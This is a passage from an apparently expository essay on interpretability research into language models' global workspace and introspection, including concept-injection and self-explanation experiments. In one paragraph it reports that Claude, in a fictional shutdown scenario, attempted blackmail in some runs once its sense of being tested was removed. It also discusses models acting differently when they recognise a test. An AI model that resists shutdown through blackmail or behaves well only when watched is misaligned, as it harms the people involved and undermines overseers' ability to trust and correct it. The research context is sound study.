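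The lens reveals steps that never appear in the output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers. Replacing the spider direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Similar swaps redirected the answer in 70% of 50 such questions. In a rhyming couplet, the model had planned to end a line with "fight". Replacing the planned word with "light" also changed the word before it, so "coming fight" became "morning light".

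The workspace accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, and most of what a model represents about a concept lies outside it. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation patterns for various concepts into the part that the workspace directions could express, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped in a different item before it answered. Swapping only the workspace part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

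Many tasks don't need the workspace. When the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Models also track the number of characters in a line to break it at the right place, but the count appears in the workspace only when the task is to report it or reason with it.

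To see which other abilities would survive, the researchers removed the ten most active workspace directions at every position across a range of layers. Even the heaviest removal hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment, but accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Performance on mathematical problems fell less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because the written text then stored what the workspace would otherwise have held.

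This resembles one half of the design Ruthenis imagined, in which a planner works with a shared, readable store while opaque habits operate around it. The other half has not been found. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the workspace consists of "clearly encapsulated modules that serve specific functions". It could be many distinct habits or a single process that can't be separated into parts. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that the workspace itself runs on the same units as everything else, whereas their theory of the brain predicts dedicated neurons.

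In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the central claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results overwhelming but is less sure of the store's detailed properties. He also expects the lens to miss some concepts and give false alarms, partly because it has directions only for single words or word fragments. For example, "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries.

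### Signs of conflict

If a model had parts with different aims, those aims should sometimes conflict. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes when there was no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then made its reply begin with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the workspace, yet the model argued for the imposed choice in 88% of cases. When they imposed a factual error or a choice that plainly contradicted the views of a person in the prompt, the model argued for it in 3% of cases.

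An influence towards the original preference may have lost to an influence towards continuing the text consistently. Or the signal may only register the mismatch, without pushing the model towards its original choice. To show that two influences compete, an experimenter would have to strengthen the signal and see whether the model began to argue for its original choice.

In another experiment, set in a fictional office, Claude read emails revealing an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the workspace directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which reflect a suspicion that the scenario is a test. After this change, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, although in most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds.

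Shard theory can easily explain why a model acts differently when it recognises a test, since recognising the test would keep one of the model's influences inactive. A single set of preferences could also explain it, because an agent with one utility function would act differently if it thought the stakes were imaginary. The maze evidence is ambiguous in the same way. A change of behaviour between contexts shows that something in the context matters, but many decision rules, with or without sub-agents, would produce that change.

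### Parts without goals, or tendencies without borders

These findings don't establish that any of the parts is an agent. The experiments mostly involve reading a part's activity or overwriting it, whereas the test for agency from Kenton and colleagues involves changing what the part's actions achieve and checking whether it adapts.

The sceptical voice in a chain of reasoning would be a good candidate for this test. Suppose the prompt says that a grader will throw out any solution with more than three objections in it. A sub-agent that aims at correct answers should then save its objections for serious errors, while a reflex that writes "wait" after any surprising number would not become more selective. As with the shopping assistant, the experimenter would have to record the objections before later layers filter them. If earlier activations still encoded the same trivial objections and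 later layers discarded most of them, the sceptical voice would be a subsystem rather than a sub-agent.

Trained models may even contain a continuum of tendencies, with borders drawn only by the people and tools that describe them. Researchers can add a trait direction at any strength and blend it with others. The judge of the reasoning chains had to report a whole number of voices, whether or not the text contained distinct ones. Barez and colleagues list related problems with sparse autoencoders, which may split one feature into several, duplicate it, or find different features when retrained from another random starting point. As the two pairs of pooled distributions showed, it's impossible to tell which division is right from a system's output alone.

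Still, some boundaries inside trained networks are sharp. Gurnee and colleagues took sixteen pairs of country names and blended the inputs for the two names in each pair in varying proportions. They placed each blend after words such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activations shifted gradually from those for one country to those for the other as the proportions changed. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations stayed close to those for one country until the proportions reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to those for the other.

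The same design could test for borders between motives. An experimenter could blend the activation patterns for a cautious and a reckless persona in varying proportions, and record both the later activations and the model's choices. If behaviour stayed stable across a wide range of blends and then switched suddenly, that would be evidence of distinct parts. The evidence would be stronger if separately trained autoencoders placed the border in the same position and removing one persona left the other intact. Gradual change would suggest a continuum. A sharp border wouldn't make either persona an agent, since a light switch also has two distinct states. But if the border moved with every new autoencoder or judge, two equally careful systems could examine the same network and list different parts.

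## Experiments on whether models notice their own internal states

Researchers can read plans, character traits and a shared workspace from a network's activations, though they can't always say where one part ends and another begins. A model answering a question about itself doesn't have the researchers' tools. Lindsey tested whether Claude models could still notice the contents of their own activations, without training for the task. Asking them isn't enough, because models were trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them without examining their own activations. Lindsey therefore changed the activations in a known way and checked whether the models' answers changed to match.

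### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey obtained a pattern for bread by asking the model to talk about bread and recording its activations just before it answered. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average to isolate what was specific to bread. In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in some trials. He then multiplied the pattern by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer, continuing while the model answered. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

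An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model can also infer an injection from what it has just written. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If a state worth reporting occurred in 1% of conversations, and a model reported it 20% of the time but raised false alarms in 3% of the other conversations, only about 6% of its reports would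 be correct.

Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while very strong ones dominated the answer or garbled it. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When the injection was a random pattern as large as a strong concept injection, it reported noticing something in only 9 of 100 trials, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result.

An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in wrong answers. The model might also claim a detection because doing so lets it mention the injected concept, such as bread. When Lindsey told the model it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%.

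The model did much better when the prompt described what to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injection, it answered yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without. Only 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the injected concept.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and grounded, two of the standards applied earlier to Claude's account of how it adds. He also requires internality, which means that the state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model that infers it is obsessed with bread by rereading its own answer does not meet this requirement.

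His last criterion is metacognitive representation. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates it to say "love". It might begin with "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would be true, but the model would have registered nothing about its state until it finished speaking. Answering "yes" when asked whether it notices anything unexpected requires a further step, because the stimulation pushes the model to say "love", not "yes". Lindsey regards such an answer as indirect evidence for a metacognitive representation, but did not identify one in the network.

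### Recalling an intention and controlling a thought

Two other experiments tested whether models use their earlier activations without a request to introspect, and whether they can change their activations on purpose.

Developers and users can write the beginning of a model's answer for it, a technique called prefilling. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. He then repeated the trial but injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

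Injecting a different word's pattern didn't have the same effect, nor did injecting the bread pattern after the prefilled word. The model therefore seems to draw on what it was prepared to say earlier, and not only on the text. The invented reasons show that a report can be based partly on the model's internal state and still contain false claims. The effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the network, and injecting at the layer that had worked best in the main experiment was ineffective. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general faculty.

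To test whether models can deliberately control their internal states, he asked them to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. He measured how closely the activations during the sentence matched the pattern for aquariums. The match was closer when he told models to think about aquariums, but it was usually above normal even when he told them not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word in positive or negative phrases had a much weaker effect or none.

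In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded to its normal level by the final layer, so the model represented the word without being about to output it. This kind of control doesn't require a model to know what it is doing. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may mark a word as worth attending to, using mechanisms that developed for deciding what to write about.

### Noticing that something is off, and calling it an apple

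*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its usable answers but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

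Qwen named an incorrect concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If detection gave a model some access to the content, we would expect some related wrong guesses, such as "guitar" or "music" when the injected concept was "violin". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

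On this view, the model names the right concept mostly because the injection continues while it writes, which makes the injected word more likely to appear. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often after injections in the middle and later layers. The timing also fits this explanation, since wrong names appeared about 12 words into an answer and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

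The same explanation may apply to Claude's 20% success rate, since Lindsey also kept injecting the concept during the answer. He considers it unsurprising that a model names the concept once it has noticed an injection, and finds the noticing more interesting.

Lederman and Mahowald also used stricter checks for a bias towards answering yes. They kept the wording about injections but asked Qwen whether a different model had received one. At many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself. Even at a setting where it distinguished the two cases, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% to detect Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for its own injections, so Qwen does detect some injections, but part of the raw rate comes from agreeing with a strange prompt.

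Other results suggest that the models notice more than they report. When Qwen and Llama denied an injection, the odds of "yes" against "no" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than when nothing was injected, but those odds fell in the late layers.

### How the report comes about

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated what turns such a signal into a yes-or-no answer. They used transcoders to study Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model. Transcoders are separate networks that approximate a model's blocks of neurons with features that are easier to interpret.

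Late in the model, they found "gate" features that promote the answer "no". These are typically most active when nobody has injected anything. Soon after the injection layer, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features each respond to a change in some particular direction and help to suppress the gates. One responds to geological terms, for example, and becomes more active when researchers inject "granite". In simplified form, with carrier activations e and weights w, a gate's activation is

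g = max(0, b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − wₙeₙ).

Suppose b is 10 and each of ten carriers subtracts 0.3. The gate falls only to 7, and the model still outputs "no." If each subtracts 0.9, the gate falls to 1 and the model may output "yes." Removing one carrier changes little in either case. Macar and colleagues likewise found little change when they removed small groups of real carriers.

When the researchers reset the leading gates during concept injections to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into runs without an injection made the model report one in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming the concept. When the researchers began the answer with a claim of detection and let the model fill in the concept, resetting the gates lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports the view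 that detecting an injection and identifying it are largely separate processes.

The results also suggest that detection doesn't depend on a single direction in the activations that pushes the model towards saying yes. Macar and colleagues subtracted the pattern for one well-detected concept from the pattern for another, then injected both the result and its exact opposite. In 23.3% of these pairs, both versions triggered a report, which could not happen if detection depended on one direction.

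No developer trained these models to detect injections, so the ability must be a by-product of something else. The researchers compared stages of training in OLMo, a family of open models. The model trained only to predict text couldn't tell trials with an injection from trials without one, and neither could the model that had then been trained on example answers. The ability appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In a separate comparison, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate after this method, but 13.5 points below it after training only on the better answers. The training pairs didn't have to cover any particular subject for the ability to appear.

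Post-training also seems to hide some of the detection ability it creates, because models learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's direction for refusing requests, detection at a moderate strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also report that Pearson-Vogel and others raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by including accurate information about introspection mechanisms in the prompt. A success rate measured with one prompt is therefore not an upper limit on what a model can do.

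Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked the model to locate an injected concept instead of answering yes or no. A prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model answers with a label or "none". They score only the first piece of output, so the model can't learn anything from its own answer and no other model has to judge it. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

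| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. They are also averages over several kinds of label, and performance varied with the kind used. With digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly said "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. But the models scored below chance with random patterns of the same size, so they weren't responding to size alone.

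Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. "Gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the location. Redirecting the router heads' attention to another word made that word's label the most frequent answer.

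Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much in their experiment. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the original experiment, the injection continues where the model answers, so nothing has to carry the signal there. When the injection affects one word in a list, attention heads have to carry the signal to the end of the prompt.

### Information that a model has but doesn't report

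A model may fail to report a change because no trace of the change reaches the point where the model answers, or because the model doesn't use that trace. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained to read the model's activations. They disturbed one of nine numbered sentences and tested whether the probe and the model could each identify it. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

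They followed a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through its training. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens (word fragments), the probe identified the sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model still performed at chance. In the released base model, which had no post-training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model itself scored 89.6%. The model gradually learned to use information that was available almost from the start.

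A probe on the untrained network, with random weights, located the disturbance correctly 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels. Attention carries disturbances forward whatever a network has learned, so a model needn't have a general ability to inspect its own computation to report their location. The result also depends on the layer, as the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers made the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

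The base model's success is consistent with the failure of base models at yes-or-no detection, because choosing among nine sentences only requires comparing them. To answer "no" when nothing has happened, a model needs a standard for what is normal. Macar and colleagues found that the gates that appear to provide this standard develop mainly during post-training.

### Labels that the input gives away

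*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, argues that researchers have claimed too much about introspection in LLMs. It holds that a test of introspection must ask for an answer that can't be recovered from the input alone, and that the model must produce this answer by representing something about its own processing, not merely by processing.

Several earlier tests fail the first condition. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had a model read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. They found a direction in the model's activations that separated the ethical actions from the unethical ones, and labelled each description by its position along that direction. They then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. They took its success as evidence that it could monitor its activations, because the labels came from those activations.

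But the labels also largely tracked whether an action was unethical, which the model could judge by reading the description. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel shuffled the ethical labels before finding the direction. This still produced a definite direction that a model able to inspect its activations could have used, but the direction no longer corresponded to ethics. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

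Ji-An and colleagues also used directions that they found without ethical labels, by looking for those along which activations vary most. For these directions, a simple classifier given only the initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model or better.

The same problem affected a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues in which a model's knowledge conflicted with its prompt. For example, the model might know that Paris is the capital of France while the prompt says it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations represented each answer, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Llama 3 70B correctly predicted the strength of its original belief 46% of the time. A classifier given only a pair of names such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that they conflicted, was right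 50% of the time.

These controls show that the successes didn't require access to internal states, but they leave open whether the models had such access. The critique doesn't claim otherwise. Concept injection avoids the problem because the text is the same with and without an injection.

### A prompt that looks like an injection

The objection to concept injection is that, in Lindsey's trials, something was unusual exactly when the model's activations had been altered. A model that noticed only that something was unusual would therefore get the same score as one that noticed the alteration. To separate the two, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a "gaslight" condition, in which they did not alter the activations but began the prompt with text telling the model it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up.

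When models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they often reported an injection in these trials. Gemma-3-27B did so in 48.5% of them, and in 10.9% of trials with a real injection. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B gave each answer in one version of this test.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
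|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Pushed a concept in the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama noticed most of the injections but attributed them to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. When it reported interference of either kind, it said the cause was an injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a push in the prompt, a small difference given how much the rates varied between concepts. With another wording, it performed near chance and favoured "injection". Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

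The test also has weaknesses. The gaslight text is visible in the prompt, so a model could identify it by reading, without introspection. Llama failed to do so in most trials, which suggests that it had trouble with the question as well as with its internal states. The researchers also used the injection settings that the models detected best, which were mostly in very early layers, such as layer 2 in Llama. An injection that early may reach later layers in much the same form as unusual text does. Injections around two-thirds of the way through the model, where Opus 4.1 did best, might be easier to tell apart from a prompt. Outsiders can't check this on the Claude models because Anthropic doesn't give them access to the activations.

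### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can also be introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective if the report depends on the change, the change affects the report through a path inside the network, and the answer isn't a direct translation of the change into words. The pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected, so "yes, I detect something" meets the last requirement better than "bread" does.

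Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but few people would say that the rule monitors itself. They suggest that evidence of self-monitoring would be stronger if the supposed self-representation responded to different kinds of abnormality, if the model also used it for something else, such as hedging an answer, and if it could be distinguished from the cue that normally triggers it.

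Existing findings partly meet these standards. Random patterns of the same size as concept patterns rarely triggered correct reports, so the models aren't using the simple size rule. The evidence carriers in Gemma respond to many kinds of change. The prefilling experiment comes closest to showing a use, because the model drew on its earlier activations to decide whether to disown a word. No one has shown that the gates help a model decide when to trust its own conclusions.

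If introspection only requires a report to depend causally on the state it describes, some models can notice by introspection that something has disturbed them. The evidence that they can also tell what the disturbance means by introspection is much weaker, because steering can explain many of the correct names they give.

Definitions of introspection differ mainly in how much importance they give to privileged access. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give it less. As Lindsey presents their definition, a self-report has to describe an internal state accurately through a causal process that links the two. Song and colleagues object that a model could meet this definition by reading its own transcript, which anyone else could do just as well. They require a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with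 the same amount of computation or less.

Models have done poorly by that stricter standard. Song and colleagues found that a model predicts another model's answers better the more similar the two are, and that a model has no advantage in predicting its own answers beyond what this similarity explains. An AI system's account of its usual behaviour might therefore be no better than one from a near-copy. Lindsey distinguishes introspection, which concerns a state that exists now, from self-modelling, which can rely on general familiarity with one's own abilities. Predicting how one would answer a question is self-modelling.

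A near-copy of the model that saw only the prompt would have no way of knowing about an injected concept. But the model loses this advantage over an observer that can read its activations. Rubin and colleagues' probe, a simple linear classifier, was more accurate than the model at every reported stage of training, although it needed labelled examples and the model didn't.

### From one concept to a whole decision structure

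A mechanism that detects anomalies is badly suited to finding a system's own motives. A shopping assistant's preference for low prices influences every recommendation it makes, so nothing unusual happens when the preference is active. If the assistant worked like Gemma, its gates would stay on and it would truthfully report no disturbance. If someone suddenly doubled the strength of the preference, the assistant might notice a change but be unable to say what it was.

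A model describing its own decision structure must also correctly report which goals are at work, how strong each one is and what rule combines them. If it reported each of these three facts correctly 20% of the time, and the successes were independent, it would get all three right in 0.8% of attempts. Better prompts could improve the odds, but Lindsey found signs that different tasks use separate mechanisms, so a model that can notice an injected word may not be able to report how it weighs two goals. He lists preferences and behavioural tendencies among the states that researchers have yet to test with injection.

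None of the closest results shows that a model can notice its own competing parts. The models that reported their five random preferences might have been recalling stored facts. Injection changes a model's internal state from one trial to the next, so the model can't report that state by recalling a stored fact, but the injected state has usually been a single concept. Lindsey also cites work in which Wang and others used a learned steering vector to make a model risk-seeking and found that the model could describe this tendency. Risk-seeking is a motive, but the experiment involved only one, so it doesn't test how a model reports on competing parts.

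The missing experiment would change how a model makes a simple decision during a conversation. Researchers would first find two directions in a shopping assistant's activations, one that makes it favour low prices and one that makes it favour fast delivery, and measure their effects on its choices. They would then keep the prompt the same and strengthen one direction in some trials and the other in the rest. The model would not have been trained to report such changes. Before recommending anything, it would have to say which consideration counted for more and how much extra delivery time it would accept to save ten pounds. In further trials, researchers would change how the two influences combine, for example by making slow delivery rule out an offer however cheap it is.

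Researchers would need to compare the answers with three controls: trials with an irrelevant injection of the same size, trials with an explicit request for speed or economy in the prompt, and a second model given the same prompts and a record of the assistant's past choices. If the assistant's answers matched the hidden settings from trial to trial, predicted its later recommendations and were more accurate than the second model's, it would have described part of its own decision structure. If it could say only that its priorities seemed unusual, it would only have detected an anomaly.

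## Training models to explain themselves, and models as researchers on themselves

The experiment with five random preferences comes close to asking a model to describe its own decision structure, and its researchers also tried to train models to answer better. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini play 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. For example, Macbeth always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators.

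### Stating the weights behind a choice

The two options in a choice always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character took the option with the higher score,

score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅,

where the x's are the option's attributes on a common scale and the ω's are the character's random weights. If Macbeth's weights were 30 for floor area and −80 for ceiling height, he would prefer a cramped flat with low ceilings to a spacious one with high ceilings, other things being equal.

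After fine-tuning on 50 choices per character, the models made 50 new choices for each, and the researchers estimated the weights that best predicted them. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 and .87, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they would weigh each attribute. They made no choices in these conversations, so they had none to refer back to.

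The correlations of .54 and .50 between stated and learned weights mean that the statements accounted for only 25% to 30% of the variation in the learned weights. Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct statements for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to .74 and .75. The best result they cite for people reporting the weights behind their own choices is about .80.

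To see what such accuracy would be worth to a designer, suppose someone copies the stated weights into a successor. If the options vary at random, and r is the cosine of the angle between the true and stated weights (close to their correlation here), the two systems agree on a share of choices equal to

1 − arccos(r)/π.

The two would agree on about 67% of choices for r = .52 and 77% for r = .75, compared with 50% by chance. The successor would have an explicit scoring rule, but even at r = .75 it would disagree with the original on nearly a quarter of its choices.

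The training also helped with preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. For 100 new characters making choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini. Unlike the random weights, though, these preferences can be guessed from common sense. A model can score well without examining itself by choosing what most people would expect Valjean to like and then reporting those expected preferences. The experiment compares each model with its own earlier performance, not with a second model making the same guess. It also covers only choices between options with several attributes.

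Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected or only repeated something that fine-tuning had stored. If one stored fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", drives both the choices and the statements about them, the statements depend on what drives the choices. If fine-tuning stored separate information for each, someone could change the choices without changing the statements. Altering the relevant activations and checking whether the choices and statements change together would distinguish these cases.

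*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that an outsider can estimate the weights by watching enough of the model's choices, which is how the researchers obtained the correct answers. On this view, the model has an advantage only over an observer who sees a single conversation.

In 2024, Binder and others had tested a simpler ability by training models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without giving the response. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by computing its response and extracting the requested detail, without any information about why it would respond that way.

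### Questions about the inside

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about a target model's internal parts as well. They ran experiments on the target to obtain correct answers, then fine-tuned a copy of it and several other models to give those answers.

One kind of question is which inputs activate a particular direction in the activations. If the direction is active at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The direction takes the place of a word in the question, which works because the network receives every word as a list of numbers, and a direction is also a list of numbers. When two models use lists of different lengths, a trained conversion turns one into the other.

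Another kind of question is about activation patching, in which researchers replace some of the activations from one input with those from another. While the target processes "Paris is the capital of", they might substitute activations from "Rome is the capital of" at one word. The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes, and to what. In the remaining questions, the target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint.

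The researchers used two scores, both out of 100, for descriptions of directions inside Llama-3.1-8B. For directions found by a sparse autoencoder, another model compared the description with a reference. For whole activation patterns, which were not included in the training, the score is the correlation between the actual activity and the activity predicted from the description.

| Explainer | Autoencoder directions | Whole activation patterns |
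|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion starting from random values | 64 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion fitted beforehand | 74 | 34 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known direction | 59 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40 | 43 |

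Llama-3.1-8B also learned to describe itself from few examples. Trained on 0.8% of the available directions, it reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its final performance.

The other two kinds of question were about Qwen3-8B. A trained copy of Qwen predicted the full result of patching 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for Qwen without training. On questions about hints, the same three models scored 83%, 58% and 9%. The untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer changed about half the time.

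### An advantage that relatives share

*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that a model's success at interpreting its own activations may show only that it can read its own format, because a network works in its own representational space by construction, while a different network first has to learn a translation.

The table supports the objection. Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than the target, yet it did badly until it had a good conversion, which multiplied its score on whole activation patterns by 2.7. Llama-3-8B, a separate model with a compatible format, did as well as the target. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its chat version described the target's features better than the target did, scoring 57 against 43. Li and colleagues also find that an explainer does better the more closely its activations resemble the target's. They still count the pattern as privileged access, but the advantage seems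 to extend to models similar to the target.

The objection doesn't apply to hints, where every explainer reads the same ordinary text, so Qwen's 25-point lead there must have another cause. Qwen may work out its own answer with and without the hint, much as Binder's models could have done. This would give it an advantage in predicting what it will do, but wouldn't give it access to the steps that produce its answer.

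*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports an advantage for models' own explanations. A separate model predicted a model's behaviour better from that model's own explanation than from one by a model of another family that had given the same answer. The advantage appeared in every family, including Gemma 3, whose models don't write out their reasoning before answering. The comparison excluded explanations from other models in the same family, which might have been just as useful.

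### Explanations that change their subject

Li and colleagues froze the target model and trained only the copy that explained it. But when a model in use explains itself, training its explanations also changes the weights that produce its behaviour.

Belinda Li, who led the study, defines introspective interpretability by three requirements. A model's self-explanations must match its behaviour or mechanisms, the two must be causally linked, and the model must have privileged access. (Her essay carries the date 5 February 2024, but it discusses papers from late 2025, so the year is probably a mistake for 2026.)

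Li thinks the causal link between a model's behavior and its description of itself should run in both directions. If developers train a medical model to stop deferring to users' suggestions, its explanations should change accordingly. If they instead train it to say that it ignores users' suggestions, it should begin to ignore them. Developers could then change the model's behavior by changing its description of itself, which is close to what a designer of explicit parts wants. Li concedes that nobody may be able to enforce this link for every kind of change.

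Training can make a correct explanation false, as in Li's acid reflux example. Suppose a model answers A when a question contains "Hint: A", and B when it doesn't. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After many training steps on such explanations, the model may answer B in both cases. The stored explanation is then false, but the training still rewards it. Li lists three responses: generate new explanations continuously, generate them periodically, or keep the old ones and hope the behaviour doesn't shift much.

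Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that keeping the old ones can work surprisingly well. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging that behaviour from changing. In outline, the training minimised

error on the old explanations + λ × change from the old behaviour,

where λ sets how strongly the training resists change. The explanations covered hints, moral judgements of stories told in the first or third person, and refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Some behaviour still changed. Where the old explanation no longer fitted, the model's new explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the brake on behaviour, the effect reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

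Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learns to reuse the computation behind its answer when it explains that answer. To test this on hints, they patched activations at many points. The effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the brake. Such reuse would explain why old examples can be good enough. If most of them still match what the model would do, a simple way for it to fit them is to work out what it would do, and that method stays correct when the behaviour changes.

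It is less clear how many examples have to be right. In one experiment, the researchers generated new explanations at every step and deliberately made some of them wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% were right, but not at 60%. Yet explanations taken entirely from a Llama model also produced the effect, even though they agreed with Qwen's original ones only 53% of the time. Accuracy on the model's current behaviour did fall from 88% to 69%. An experiment with different learning rates was also evidence against the idea that only agreement matters.

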